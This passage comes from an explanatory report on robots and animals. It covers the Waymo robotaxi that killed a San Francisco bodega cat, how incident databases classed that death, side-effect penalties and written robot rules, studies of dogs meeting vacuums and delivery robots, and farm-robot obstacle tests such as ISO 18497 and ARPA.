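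The comparison is good evidence against the claim that robotaxis are unusually deadly to animals, but it doesn't justify leaving the blind zone alone. Eskenazi complained that people who dismiss concerns by saying the cars are safer than humans ignore the possibility that the cars could be better still. A company can also correct a fault in a whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

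A driver who is worse than Waymo's software on average may still do better in a particular situation. Brigman believes a person at the wheel would have seen her and asked whether everything was all right. Cummings thinks a person could have seen the cat go under the car and checked. Both claims are plausible, though a driver looking at a phone might have missed both her and the cat. Robot mowers compare less favorably with people, because a person pushing an ordinary mower walks right behind it and has a fair view of the lawn.

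Protecting pets has since become a selling point. Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers' as robotaxi rivals clash* that Musk made the accusation while promoting an update that should help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals in difficult conditions at night. Better night vision may well save a dog that runs out from between parked cars, but it would not help a cat that is already under the car.

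### How the databases classed KitKat's death

Organisations that collect reports of accidents involving AI had trouble deciding what sort of harm KitKat's death was. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and uses AI to classify them. It does not present the results as its official view. The monitor's two entries covering KitKat are OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* and OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns*. A separate public collection also has an entry, AI Incident Database's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Reportedly Ran Over and Killed a Cat*.

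| Record | Who or what it lists as affected | How it classes the event |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's report to NHTSA | "Animal", as the other party in the crash | No injuries reported |
| OECD, first entry | The community, and the shop's property | Psychological harm |
| OECD, second entry | A living being | Physical harm (death) |
| AI Incident Database | KitKat, the public of San Francisco and animal life | Lack of capability or robustness |

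According to the first OECD entry, the death counts as an incident because people loved the cat and a shop owned it. By that reasoning, a robot mower killing a wild hedgehog would be an incident only if the hedgehog counted as part of the environment, which the monitor's definition also covers.

NHTSA's form has no obvious place for an injured animal. In a report to NHTSA (2026), Waymo wrote that a dog was hurt in a collision in June 2026, but the coded summary lists property damage and no injuries. Waymo also reported a May 2025 crash in Arizona in which a car hit a cat and then an SUV hit the car. The form lists only the SUV as the other party. Anyone who counted harm to animals from the coded fields alone would miss the cat entirely and find no injury to the dog.

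### Stop, wait, back away, warn or call someone

Once a machine has tracked an animal, stopping is usually the best response, but it can come too late or cause a second accident. In 2023 a Waymo car with a human safety operator on board detected a small dog but still hit it, according to OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Dog in San Francisco While in Autonomous Mode* (2023). The car in Arizona braked for the cat, touched it and stopped, and the cat ran away. The SUV behind then hit the stationary car, and another car hit the SUV. Nobody reported an injury, but the crash set off an airbag and at least one vehicle needed towing.

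A mower has no traffic behind it, so a sudden stop carries little risk unless the mower comes to rest on an animal. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a car in Arizona that stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out, and stayed there. A heavy farm robot programmed to treat stopping as always safe could stay on top of a lamb in the same way.

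Steering away can help when there isn't enough distance to stop. The car in the June 2026 collision was slowing down and moving left when the dog, still crossing the road, ran into its front right side. Afterwards the dog's leash was stuck under the front tyre. Even a small movement could have dragged the dog, so the car needed to stay still until somebody freed the leash.

Moving after a collision can be far worse than staying put. In October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she landed beneath a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the taxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it was the wrong choice here because she was in the taxi's blind zone. Cummings thinks Waymo should have paid more attention to that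 case, and she called KitKat's death entirely foreseeable.

Backing away has the same weakness. It works well for freeing an animal that a robot has pressed against a wall, if nothing is behind the robot. But when KitKat was between the front and rear wheels, driving in either direction would have brought a wheel towards him. Many robot mowers turn and drive off after a bump, which could take the blades over an animal that has slipped under the housing. Switching the blades off first removes much of that danger, although the wheels can still hurt a small animal.

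Waiting is harmless in most gardens, but it protects an animal only if the machine waits for the animal to leave. The taxi stood still for the 25 seconds that KitKat spent underneath, but it was picking up passengers, and it left once the woman had moved out of its path. Nothing in its behaviour suggests that the cat influenced when it left. Waiting is also impractical with animals that hide by keeping still. A hedgehog may uncurl and walk off after a few minutes, but a fawn can lie in the same spot for hours, which would hold up a mower for as long as it waited.

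A warning sound might drive an animal away or into greater danger. Brigman had petted KitKat twenty minutes earlier and called to him gently, but KitKat still retreated towards the wheel that killed him. A loud beep could easily have had the same effect. Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mission Local that it is hard to predict how an animal will react to a vehicle's movements. Startling the gulls in Boston got them off the road, but a hedgehog or a fawn may stay put. A robot that warns an animal should therefore keep its wheels and blades still until it has detected the animal leaving.

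The remaining option is to call a person, who can look under the machine and lift out any animal there. Waymo's passengers can reach someone with a button on the car's screen or in an app. According to the New York Times, a bystander can only scan a QR code on the car's exterior, which opens a page of contact details. Brigman had a few seconds to act and wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream. Afterwards she wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car, which her partner thought far too risky.

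An external stop button would have been quicker, though pranksters could use it to strand passengers. Robot mowers generally have a stop button already, and pressing it as a prank only interrupts the mowing.

A person helping remotely through a camera can't see into the blind zone either. An owner at work who gets an alert from a vacuum cleaner may see a picture of an empty floor and press "resume". The alert should at least include a warning that something went under the robot and has not come out. If nobody answers, a domestic robot can stay off, unlike a driverless taxi in a traffic lane.

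### Subtracting a penalty for side effects

Designers cannot plan a response for every animal in every position, so researchers have looked for general ways to avoid harms that a machine's goal omits. Many robots choose actions by estimating a reward, a number that measures how well they are doing the task. One proposal is to subtract a penalty for everything else the robot changes:

$$R' = R - \lambda D$$

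Here *R* is the reward for the task, *D* measures how much the robot has changed its surroundings, and λ sets how much those changes matter. In the simplest version, *D* is the number of objects whose condition differs from what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Such a penalty could discourage harms that no designer thought of. For example, the vacuum cleaner in Florida that smeared animal faeces around a house would have lost reward for every patch of floor it dirtied.

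The usual example is a robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can gain 3 points by taking a shortcut, which breaks a vase in one case and injures a cat in another. Each counts as one changed object, so *D* is 1 in both cases. If λ is 2, the robot gains 3 points and loses 2, so it takes the shortcut both times. If λ is 5, it spares the vase and the cat, but it also won't move a slipper to gain 3 points for cleaning. A moved slipper counts as one changed object too, so it carries the same penalty as an injured cat whatever the value of λ.

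Giving each object a weight, such as 1,000 for the cat, 1 for the vase and 0.01 for the slipper, solves the problem only for objects that somebody has listed. The penalty was supposed to cover things that nobody had thought to list.

In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more refined measure called relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making situations impossible to return to. The robot gets almost no penalty for moving the slipper, because someone can put it back. It gets a large penalty for breaking a vase or killing a cat, perhaps the same for both, because neither can be undone. It may get no penalty for terrifying a cat so that it hides under a bed all afternoon, if the cat comes out in the evening and everything is back as it was.

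Unlike vases, cats also move by themselves. If the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it is penalized whenever the cat walks into the kitchen, and it could avoid the penalty by blocking the door. Comparing the room with what would have happened without the robot avoids this problem, but requires the software to predict where the cat would have gone. *D* can include only what the robot represents. If the software drops a cat from its map because the cat goes under the robot, driving off incurs no penalty, however large the weight on cats.

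### Giving robots written rules

A designer can also set these priorities with a language model, by writing in plain words that animals matter more than slippers and relying on the model's general knowledge to fill in the details. A programmer had to write each branch of LADYBIRD's decision tree, but a language model can apply a general rule to cases that no one wrote down.

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *AutoRT*, using robots with a wheeled base and one arm. Over seven months the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four office buildings, with more than 20 working at once and one person supervising three to five. One model described what a robot's camera showed and listed five objects. A language model then proposed tasks based on the description and a set of rules, which Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. Next, a language model checked each proposal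 against the rules and could reject it. Some of the rules were adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and others covered what the robot could lift. The safety rules discouraged tasks that involved people, animals, sharp or fragile objects, or electrical equipment.

If a cat were sitting beside a sponge, these rules should lead the model to reject "pick up the cat" and accept "pick up the sponge". However, bystander animals are not usually hurt by being the object of a task. The rules apply when the robot chooses a task and don't control the path of its arm, which could still hit the cat's tail. They also depend on the first model mentioning the cat, which it may not do if five other things on the counter are more noticeable. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that such models offer "no guarantees on safety" even with correct instructions, and added conventional safety controls to the robots.

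*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how well rules work. Part of it uses ordinary pictures from robots' cameras, to which a model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another model drew it in. Another part uses short scenarios based on hospital records of injuries. The model under test judges whether an instruction is undesirable in the circumstances, and is scored on how often it agrees with people.

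The best set of rules, which a model had generated from examples of things going wrong, scored 84.3%, higher than rules written by people and higher than no rules. Automatic revision, which tended to make rules more general, raised the score of one generated set from 68.7% to 80.6%. Very short rules relied more on the model's existing tendency to behave well, while long, detailed rules remained more effective when someone had tampered with the model.

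A score of 84.3% means that the model disagreed with people about roughly one instruction in six. Some of those errors would make a robot refuse a harmless job, and others would let it do a harmful one. We can infer little about animals from the score, because hospitals record injuries to people, and the paper's main examples of common-sense safety concern people and belongings. The form of the question is also a limitation, because an acceptable instruction such as "Mow the lawn" can become harmful when a hedgehog turns up twenty minutes later. A more relevant test would show the model a sequence of images in which an animal appears halfway through a job, goes under the robot and does not come out.

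HarvestBench, the simulated corn harvest, came closer to this because its models encountered animals in the middle of a job. Adding a few lines about the tractor made one model far more careless. A manufacturer that relies on a written rule therefore has to test it together with the rest of the robot's instructions, and retest it whenever any of that text changes.

A model's response time limits what written rules can do. If a model takes a second to respond, a farm mower travelling at 12 km/h covers more than three metres in that time, so emergency stops are better left to simple, fast controls. A parked machine has much more time. It can check with a model or its owner whether anything has gone underneath, and keep its wheels and blades locked until it receives an answer.

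## Moving around pets without frightening them

A robot vacuum cleaner has to cover the floor and a delivery robot has to travel along the pavement, so both regularly pass close to pets. Unlike a parked robot with a cat underneath it, they can't always wait for the animal to leave. Because these machines are slow and fairly light, they probably frighten animals more often than they injure them. Fright is harder to notice than an injury and much harder to count.

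### Living with a robot vacuum

*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, a study of people's cleaning habits, contains one of the few accounts of how pets react to robot vacuums. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) gave Roombas to nine Swiss households and visited each five times over about six months. Five households had pets, with four cats, two dogs and two tortoises between them. Two cats and one dog were afraid of the robot. The other dog barked at it and apparently tried to bite it, and the other two cats, which lived together, played with it. The study did not record how the tortoises reacted.

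Six cats and dogs are too few to estimate how often the robot frightens pets, and the long paper has only a few sentences about them. Most of the people found the noise annoying, so they tended to run the robot when they were out, and nobody saw how a pet behaved alone with it. A frightened pet didn't necessarily stop a family from using the robot. Judging by who owned which animals, one of the frightened cats lived with a family that had made the robot part of its routine by the end of the study.

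Even when owners watch their pets around a robot, they have to guess what the animals feel. Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* describes an earlier study in which one family said their cat sat near the Roomba "to keep it company", while another thought their elderly dog was scared of it. The second guess is more believable, but neither family had much evidence.

Owners can also overlook fear. *Stress-Related Behaviors in Companion Dogs Exposed to Common Household Noises* (Grigg, Chou and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 386 dog owners. Of these, 255 said that their dog was not fearful, but 170 said that it was afraid of loud noises, so at least 39 gave both answers. The study also examined online videos of dogs reacting to household noises. Most of the people in the videos found the dogs' behaviour funny, and few expressed concern. The videos show that some owners laugh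 at signs of fear, but not how owners usually respond, because people post videos that amuse them.

In the same survey, 69 owners said that their dog reacted to appliances such as vacuum cleaners and washing machines, and 12 called the reaction extreme. Beeps seemed to be worse, with 112 dogs reacting to them, 34 of them extremely. Only one of the 57 individual videos featured a robot vacuum, so the evidence about robots is indirect. Still, if a robot beeps when it gets stuck under a sofa, the beeping may frighten a dog more than the motor does. A message to the owner's phone would alert the owner just as well.

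Ordinary vacuum cleaners frighten many dogs too. In *Behavioural adaptation of 158 rescued dogs from abroad*, owners in Germany reported that roughly one dog in two feared particular objects. Vacuum cleaners were a common trigger, as were brooms and bins. The fear often passed in about two minutes, but some dogs settled only once someone had taken the thing away or switched it off. Rescued dogs may be more nervous than most. A robot vacuum is generally quieter than an ordinary one, but it may run for an hour with nobody home to turn it off.

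### Injuries, and a hacked robot

There is much less evidence that robot vacuums injure pets. InterVac Design, a vendor that argues against robot vacuums, mentions in one line reports of brushes catching tails, fur or whiskers, but describes no particular case. There seems to be no well-documented case in English of a robot vacuum injuring a cat or dog, though there may be some in other languages or in complaints that manufacturers have not published.

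A robot vacuum's brush could catch and injure a pet. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) describes a South Korean woman who needed the fire department to free her hair from a robot vacuum. A brush that can hold a person by the hair could presumably hold a long-haired cat by the tail. Most cats would move away in time, but a deaf or very old one asleep on the carpet might not. A loose hamster or lizard is probably in more danger, because the brush could catch its body. Nobody seems to have studied this, but owners can protect small pets by shutting them in their cages before the robot starts.

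In one of the clearest reports of a robot vacuum distressing a pet, hackers took control of an Ecovacs robot in Los Angeles in May 2024 and chased a dog around the house with it while shouting abuse through its speakers, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. A manufacturer that wants to protect pets therefore has to secure the robot's remote controls as well as improve its sensors.

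### Robots that recognise pets

Several manufacturers advertise robot vacuums that recognise pets. Roborock (2024) claims that two of its models identify animals, stop the main brush and move to the side to avoid scaring them. Ecovacs' *Why Are Cats Scared Of Vacuums?* claims, more vaguely, that a camera steers the robot safely. Stopping the brush removes the most likely cause of injury and some of the noise, but only if the robot recognises the pet in time. The manufacturers give no figures for how often that happens.

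In the same press release, a member of Roborock's research team says that a robot must keep cleaning "diligently" when dogs bother it. The speaker was probably thinking of a playful dog that paws at the machine. But a dog that barks at a robot and tries to bite it may well be frightened, and a robot that keeps coming back is likely to frighten it more. Since the robot probably can't distinguish a playful dog from a frightened one, it could clean another room and return later.

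Independent reviewers test how well robot vacuums avoid obstacles, but the two most detailed public descriptions of such tests mention no animals and no objects that move or resemble a pet. Lanctot's *Our Robot Vacuum Tests* describes a room containing shoes, socks, cables, a steel pet bowl and two piles of fake pet waste. Each robot cleans the room three times, and only its worst run counts. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026* describes a course of 24 objects, including cords, shoes, toys and simulated waste. In November 2026 the best robot avoided all 24, and the other four in the top five each avoided 23.

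Judging by these scores, a good robot would probably avoid the body of a sleeping cat, which is much bigger than a shoe. The tail could be more difficult. Vacuum Wars lists thin, flexible, low objects such as charging cables and drawstrings among the hardest to avoid, and a tail lying flat on a carpet is fairly similar. The scores also don't measure whether a robot frightens animals.

Manufacturers can promise more about avoiding pet waste than about not frightening pets. iRobot's *Pet Owner Official Promise* covers new Roombas for up to a year if they fail to avoid solid cat or dog waste, and it covers nothing else. This limit is understandable, since waste stays still and a smear on the carpet is easy to prove, while a cat that hides in fright leaves no such evidence.

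Designers can do far more for cats when cats are the intended users. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (2024) describes Cat Royale, an art project in which a robot arm offered three cats more than 500 play activities. The cats spent six hours a day with the arm for twelve days. The team chose and adapted the arm, and wrote software to track the cats and recommend games. A vacuum manufacturer cannot study each customer's cat in this way, and Roborock points out that suiting pets in general is difficult, although suiting a single pet is not.

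Owners therefore have to do some of the work of getting pets used to the robot. Roborock recommends introducing the vacuum cleaner gradually, from a distance, and giving the pet treats while it stays calm. Ecovacs suggests rubbing a cloth on the cat's cheeks and then on the vacuum cleaner, so that it smells familiar. Neither company offers evidence that its advice works, but following it costs little and is unlikely to do harm if the owner stops when the pet is upset.

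### Dogs and delivery robots

An owner can introduce a dog to a vacuum cleaner over several days, but the dog may meet a delivery robot without warning. Heli Väätäjä, Sari Tapio and Jonna Häkkilä surveyed people about 212 dogs that had met such robots during a grocery delivery pilot. Tran and colleagues report that at the first meeting 61% of the dogs were neutral, 8% avoided the robot and 9% reacted aggressively. About 36 dogs therefore reacted negatively. The remaining fifth or so may have been curious or friendly.

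The owners reported these reactions themselves, and nobody checked them. A frozen dog can look calm, so some of the dogs reported as neutral may have been frightened, as the survey of household noises suggests. But owners whose dogs had reacted badly may have been more willing to answer, which would make the negative share too high. The figure of around one dog in six is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies to a first meeting with one kind of robot.

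More worryingly, many of the dogs that reacted badly in the survey did not get used to delivery robots, and Zhang and Smith add that some owners began to avoid narrow pavements where they expected to meet one. Animals often show habituation, reacting less to something that keeps happening and does them no harm. Some of the experts whom Tran and colleagues interviewed thought that dogs might get used to the robots in this way as the novelty wore off. Anxious dogs may be the least likely to adapt, since in the earlier comparison with healthy dogs they were more prone to freeze or keep away from the robot.

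Väätäjä and colleagues suggested that the dogs disliked how the robots drove in straight lines and suddenly changed their movement. One dog went to investigate a stationary robot and became frightened and aggressive when the robot abruptly set off again. This might not have happened if the robot had waited for the dog to walk away and then started slowly. Sound could also matter, because dogs hear ultrasound and may hear a sensor or warning signal that engineers can't.

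### Guide dogs

Even a mild reaction can be serious in a guide dog, because its handler relies on it to walk down the street safely. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) reports the experiences of people with visual impairments around service robots. One participant, Kat, was nervous because she would not know whether her dog was about to walk into a delivery robot. The robots were too uncommon for trainers to have prepared guide dogs for them. Unfamiliar sounds from robots can also make a guide dog hesitate or lead its handler the wrong way.

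Some handlers have described a dog and a robot blocking the pavement because neither would give way. A pilot by the British charity Guide Dogs and the delivery-robot maker Starship Technologies may help explain this. The robots approached guide dogs from the front, from behind and at road crossings. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), no dog reacted negatively, and most stopped and waited for the robot to approach. The charity planned to train new dogs to do the same, treating a robot like any other obstacle.

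The result is encouraging about fear, but with reservations. Verdict reports more cautiously that there was no negative reaction that could pose a specific issue, which leaves room for mild ones. The robot's manufacturer was also a partner in the pilot. Trainers choose guide dogs for their calm temperament, so owners of nervous pets can learn very little from the result.

If a guide dog and a robot each stop for the other, both will get stuck. It is easier to update the robots than to retrain every guide dog, so the robot should be the one to give way. It could pull over to the edge of the pavement well before it reaches the dog and stay there until the dog and handler have passed. It would need to leave enough room for both of them and pull over in a way that dogs find easy to interpret.

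### A robot that curves around a dog

Zhang and Smith tested whether a robot that curves around a dog causes less stress than one that drives straight past. They expected it would, because in encounters between dogs, and between dogs and people, a straight, face-on approach can signal a threat, while a curved approach tends to reduce tension. They ran the trials in the home of their only subject, an 11-month-old shepherd cross. When she met delivery robots outdoors, she froze, barked or backed away, despite efforts to get her used to them.

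The test robot was 25 centimetres long and 18 high, and it travelled at 30 centimetres per second. Once the dog was used to it standing still, the researchers measured her alert distance, the distance at which an animal first visibly reacts to an approaching machine. The first time the robot moved towards her, she got up and retreated when it was about 96 centimetres away. The next two times, she reacted at about 60 centimetres. The researchers attributed the first reaction to novelty and used 60 centimetres as her alert distance.

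On a straight pass, the robot drove four metres past the dog in 13.3 seconds. On a curved pass, it drove straight until it was 60 centimetres from her and then turned aside. Its software couldn't steer it smoothly along a curve, so it followed a rough quarter-circle made of straight segments and stopped to turn on the spot between them. Each segment had a length of

$$\ell = 2 \cdot AD \cdot \sin\left(\frac{45^\circ}{N-1}\right)$$

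where *AD* is the alert distance and *N* is the number of times the robot stops to turn. With four stops there are three segments, each covering 30 degrees of the quarter-circle, and each is 2 × 60 × sin 15°, or about 31 centimetres long. The robot first turned 75 degrees to the side. It then turned back by 30 degrees after each of the first two segments and by 15 degrees after the third, which left it facing its original direction. Ten stops would have produced a rounder path, with segments of about 10 centimetres, but also six more interruptions.

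The dog watched six passes. The recovery time runs from when the robot left her view to when she accepted a treat.

| Pass | Path | What the dog did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Stared, froze, retreated, then approached the robot from behind | 30 s |
| 2 | Curved | Stared, froze, then fled at speed | 37 s |
| 3 | Straight | Stared | 12 s |
| 4 | Curved | Stared, froze, retreated | 22 s |
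| 5 | Straight | Stared briefly | None needed |
| 6 | Curved | Stared briefly | None needed |

The curve seemed to make things worse, the opposite of what Zhang and Smith had expected. They explain this with a distinction from research on how people interpret robots. A movement is predictable if someone who knows where the robot is going expects it to take that path, and legible if someone who doesn't know can work out the destination from the path. The straight pass became predictable after a repetition or two. The curve was supposed to be legible, as an early sign that the robot would keep its distance, but the robot's repeated stopping and swivelling made that sign confusing.

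That explanation is reasonable, but nobody knows whether dogs infer a robot's destination. Like the dog in the survey, this dog may just have disliked a machine that kept restarting beside her.

### What six passes can't settle

The curved passes also included four stops and lasted longer than the straight ones, at about 15.6 seconds, so the dog spent more time near the robot. The curve, the stops or the extra time could have upset her. Commercial delivery robots steer smoothly, so this result is a poor reason for their manufacturers to reject curved paths. It is more relevant to robot vacuums that jerk as they stop and move aside for a pet.

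The order of the passes also makes the result harder to interpret. A coin toss put the straight path first, and the two paths then alternated, so every curved pass followed a straight one. This should have helped the curved path, because the dog had always had one more pass to get used to the robot. The curved path did worse anyway, which makes the result a little more interesting. But a fright can also leave an animal more sensitive for a while. The next pass began only once the dog was calm enough to accept a treat, but the straight pass may still have left her on edge for the curved one.

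By the fifth pass she hardly reacted to either path, so the last pair adds almost nothing to the comparison. In both of the other two pairs, she recovered more slowly from the curved pass. Even if the path made no difference, she would recover more slowly from the same path in both pairs half the time by chance.

The dog was also unusually wary of robots, and a calmer dog might have ignored both paths. One person, who knew which path the robot was taking, watched her and took notes at the same time, with no video to check. The researchers acknowledge that because of this divided attention, her reactions may have been recorded as shorter than they were. They also note that she typically reacted to real delivery robots for a minute or more, but most of her reactions in the trials lasted less than five seconds.

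The alert distance of 60 centimetres is no more general than the rest. It had already fallen from 96 centimetres in a single day. A delivery robot travelling at 3 to 5 mph covers 60 centimetres in less than half a second, compared with two seconds for the test robot. A dog would probably also react to a bigger, faster machine from much further away. At the alert distance the dog has, by definition, already reacted, so a robot meant to reassure her should turn earlier.

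### A better experiment

A better experiment would separate the shape of the path from the stops by using four kinds of pass: straight and smooth, straight with stops, curved and smooth, and curved with stops. If the stops were the problem, dogs would react badly to both paths with stops. If dogs dislike curves, even the smooth curve would upset them. The robot should be in view for the same length of time on every pass, which researchers could arrange by starting the shorter passes further away.

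Each dog could meet the robot once on each of four days, with the robot taking a different path each time. Four orders of the paths (ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB) are enough to balance the experiment if a quarter of the dogs get each one. Every path then comes first, second, third and last equally often, and immediately follows each of the others equally often. This prevents habituation from favouring one path, and spreads any lingering fright evenly among them.

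The number of dogs depends on how much they vary. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two paths, at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers would need roughly

$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

dogs, where δ is the smallest average difference in recovery time that they care about and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from dog to dog. If δ is 10 seconds and σ is 20 seconds, *n* is 32, or eight dogs for each order. These are invented figures, and the formula is only a guide because recovery times are often zero and occasionally very long. But the number is realistic. MRCVSonline's *Dog-robot interactions studied* describes an experiment in which 41 dogs, divided into two groups, met either a "social" robot or an "asocial" one.

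The trials should include calm dogs, nervous dogs and some that have never met a delivery robot. They should take place on a quiet pavement, using a real robot or at least a mock-up that matches one in size, speed and sound. Two people could score the dogs' behaviour from videos that don't show the robot, so that they don't know which path the robot took. They should record small signs that an owner might miss, such as lip-licking and flattened ears. The handlers need to stay quiet and still, because a dog may react to its handler's nervousness.

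Retesting the dogs a month later would also be useful. The dog in the pilot lost interest in the test robot within six passes but remained afraid of delivery robots outdoors, so a dog that is calm at the end of a session may still be afraid when it next meets a robot on the street.

An experiment about fear will frighten some of its subjects, so it needs rules for stopping. The pilot had good ones. A pass would end at once if the dog retreated and refused to turn back, or vocalised for more than ten seconds, and she could go to her own bed at any time. On a pavement, a long lead and plenty of room to back away would serve the same purpose as the bed. The researchers would have to count any pass they stopped early as a bad reaction, because leaving those passes out could make the path that frightened the most dogs look like the gentlest.

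## Testing with stand-ins and enough trials

Researchers can study nervous dogs humanely if they end the test in time, but nobody should test a mower's braking on a live fawn. Testers therefore use a surrogate, an object that stands in for a person or an animal. The result should support a specific claim, for example that a given mower, travelling at 12 km/h in grass up to 60 cm high, stops for more than 99% of the fawns in its path.

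The claim could be false even if the mower stopped every time in the test. The surrogate might be easier to detect than a fawn, or the grass might be thinner than in a real meadow. The testers might have made too few runs to justify the percentage. The manufacturer might have set the mower to stop for almost anything, which would make it useless on a farm. Existing tests for farm robots deal with some of these problems, but their designers were mainly concerned with people.

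### The standard obstacle

ISO 18497 is the international standard for partly or fully autonomous farm machines. Its fourth part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers how to verify their safety. According to the introduction, the main concern of safety standards is injury to operators and bystanders, presumably human ones. The test objects and example procedures are in annexes provided for information, so a manufacturer can follow the standard without using them.

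The standard obstacle is two upright plastic cylinders stacked to a height of 80 centimetres. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, explain that it represents a seated person. The lower cylinder is 53 centimetres high and 38 across, and the upper one is 27 high and 14 across. According to COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded project on robot safety, the obstacle should be matt olive green and full of water. It would hold about 64 litres and so weigh about as much as an adult.

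Japan's National Agriculture and Food Research Organization (NARO) uses this obstacle to test driverless tractors supervised from in or near the field. Under NARO's *Autonomous Agri-machinery Test (tractors)* (2021), the tractor drives at its maximum permitted speed on a flat, paved surface. The obstacle stands in line with the tractor's centre or with either outer edge, and the testers repeat the procedure in reverse gear. When the obstacle enters the warning zone, the outer of two zones around the tractor, the tractor must give a warning signal. When it enters the hazard zone, the tractor and its implement must stop without touching it.

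A pass is good evidence that the tractor can brake in time for something it has detected, which would help an adult deer standing in the field. It is much weaker evidence about a fawn. From the front, the obstacle covers about 2,400 square centimetres, while a curled-up fawn 20 centimetres across covers roughly 310. The number of laser pulses or camera pixels that fall on an object is proportional to its area *A* divided by the square of its distance *r*. If a sensor needs the same number to detect either one, then

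$$r_{\text{fawn}} = r_{\text{obstacle}}\sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{fawn}}}{A_{\text{obstacle}}}}$$

A sensor that detects the obstacle from 10 metres would detect the fawn from only 3.6 metres. Under the earlier assumptions, a mower at 12 km/h needs about 4.4 metres to stop, so it could pass the test comfortably and still hit the fawn. The 3.6-metre detection distance is for open ground, and grass would shorten it further.

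A lidar scanning half a metre above the ground would detect the test obstacle but miss a crouching hare, which is too low. The obstacle also stands still, so the test does not cover a hare that bolts across the tractor's path. The warning signal would do little to protect a fawn that freezes.

NARO offers an optional test that is closer to what happened to KitKat. The obstacle stands in the hazard zone of a parked tractor, which must not move when the operator tells it to start. But the obstacle is 80 centimetres tall and does not fit under most machines, so a tractor could pass without being able to detect a cat between its wheels.

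### The four ARPA protocols

The French agricultural research institute INRAE developed four Agricultural Robot Performance Assessment (ARPA) protocols with robot manufacturers. ARPA 1 resembles the Japanese test. The standard obstacle stands first in the robot's path and then to one side, and the robot must detect it, give an alarm and stop before touching it. The test takes about three days, according to *ARPA 1* by AgrifoodTEF, a European network that offers such tests.

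ARPA 2 takes place in a chamber that produces fog and rain. Testers first run a blank test, without the obstacle, which can show whether the weather alone sets off the sensors. They then place the obstacle at the edge of the hazard zone, and afterwards at the edge of the warning zone, while the robot stays still. A robot that can't detect an 80-centimetre obstacle in fog is unlikely to detect a hare, but passing is little evidence that it would detect animals. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) object in *REDA* that chambers can produce individual kinds of weather but not the combinations that occur outdoors.

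ARPA 3 tests whether a robot stays inside an irregularly shaped work area. One part of the test gives the robot a route that crosses the boundary. This matters for animals because a driverless mower needs much the same ability to keep out of a patch where a drone has found a fawn.

ARPA 4 comes closest to a test for animals. According to AgrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4*, the robot drives between rows of artificial plants towards a child-sized dummy that wears non-glossy clothing and can be heated to body temperature. Piovaccari and colleagues write that the dummy is tested standing, lying along the robot's path and lying across it. The robot must stop before it or any of its tools touches the dummy.

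A robot would probably fail ARPA 4 if its sensors were too high to cover the ground ahead. However, the test's dummy represents a six-year-old lying down, which is more than a metre long, several times the width of a curled-up fawn, and wears clothes instead of fur. The dummy also lies between the plants, whereas a fawn lies among them. *Mobile Ground-Truth 3D Detection Environment for Agricultural Robot Field Testing* (Barrelmeyer, Stiene and colleagues, 2025) names ARPA 1, 2 and 3 as example procedures in the ISO standard. ARPA 4, the only one with a warm, low target, apparently isn't among them.

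The table sums up what a pass would suggest about three animals.

| Test | Fawn lying in grass | Hare | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARO, ARPA 1 | The machine can brake in time if it detects the fawn | The same for a still hare, nothing about a running one | The same for a cat in front, nothing about one underneath |
| ARPA 2 | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| ARPA 3 | The machine could probably avoid a patch marked around the fawn | Little, because the hare may move | The machine stays out of the yard next door |
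| ARPA 4 | The sensors can detect a low, warm body, though a larger one | The same, if the hare keeps still | The same for a cat in front, nothing about one underneath |

The manufacturer's representative helps configure the robot for the ARPA tests, and AgrifoodTEF states that the final report belongs exclusively to the customer. That is reasonable for a service that helps companies develop products, but someone who buys a robot because it "passed ARPA 4" may never find out how sensitive its settings were or how often it stopped unnecessarily.

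COVR's protocol covers a wider range of conditions, including day and night, fog, dust, rain and plants of different heights. If a robot relies on vision, though, testers can't use plants taller than the standard obstacle, because they would hide it. COVR adds that it is safer to keep robots out of vegetation about as tall as a person. For fawns, the same advice would mean keeping robots out of grass about as tall as a fawn, which would rule out mowing hay.

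COVR includes domestic animals among the things a robot should not harm, and recommends a test object smaller than the smallest thing the robot may meet. On a farm with cats, the test object would be smaller than a cat, but the protocol specifies the 80-centimetre obstacle.

### What an animal surrogate needs

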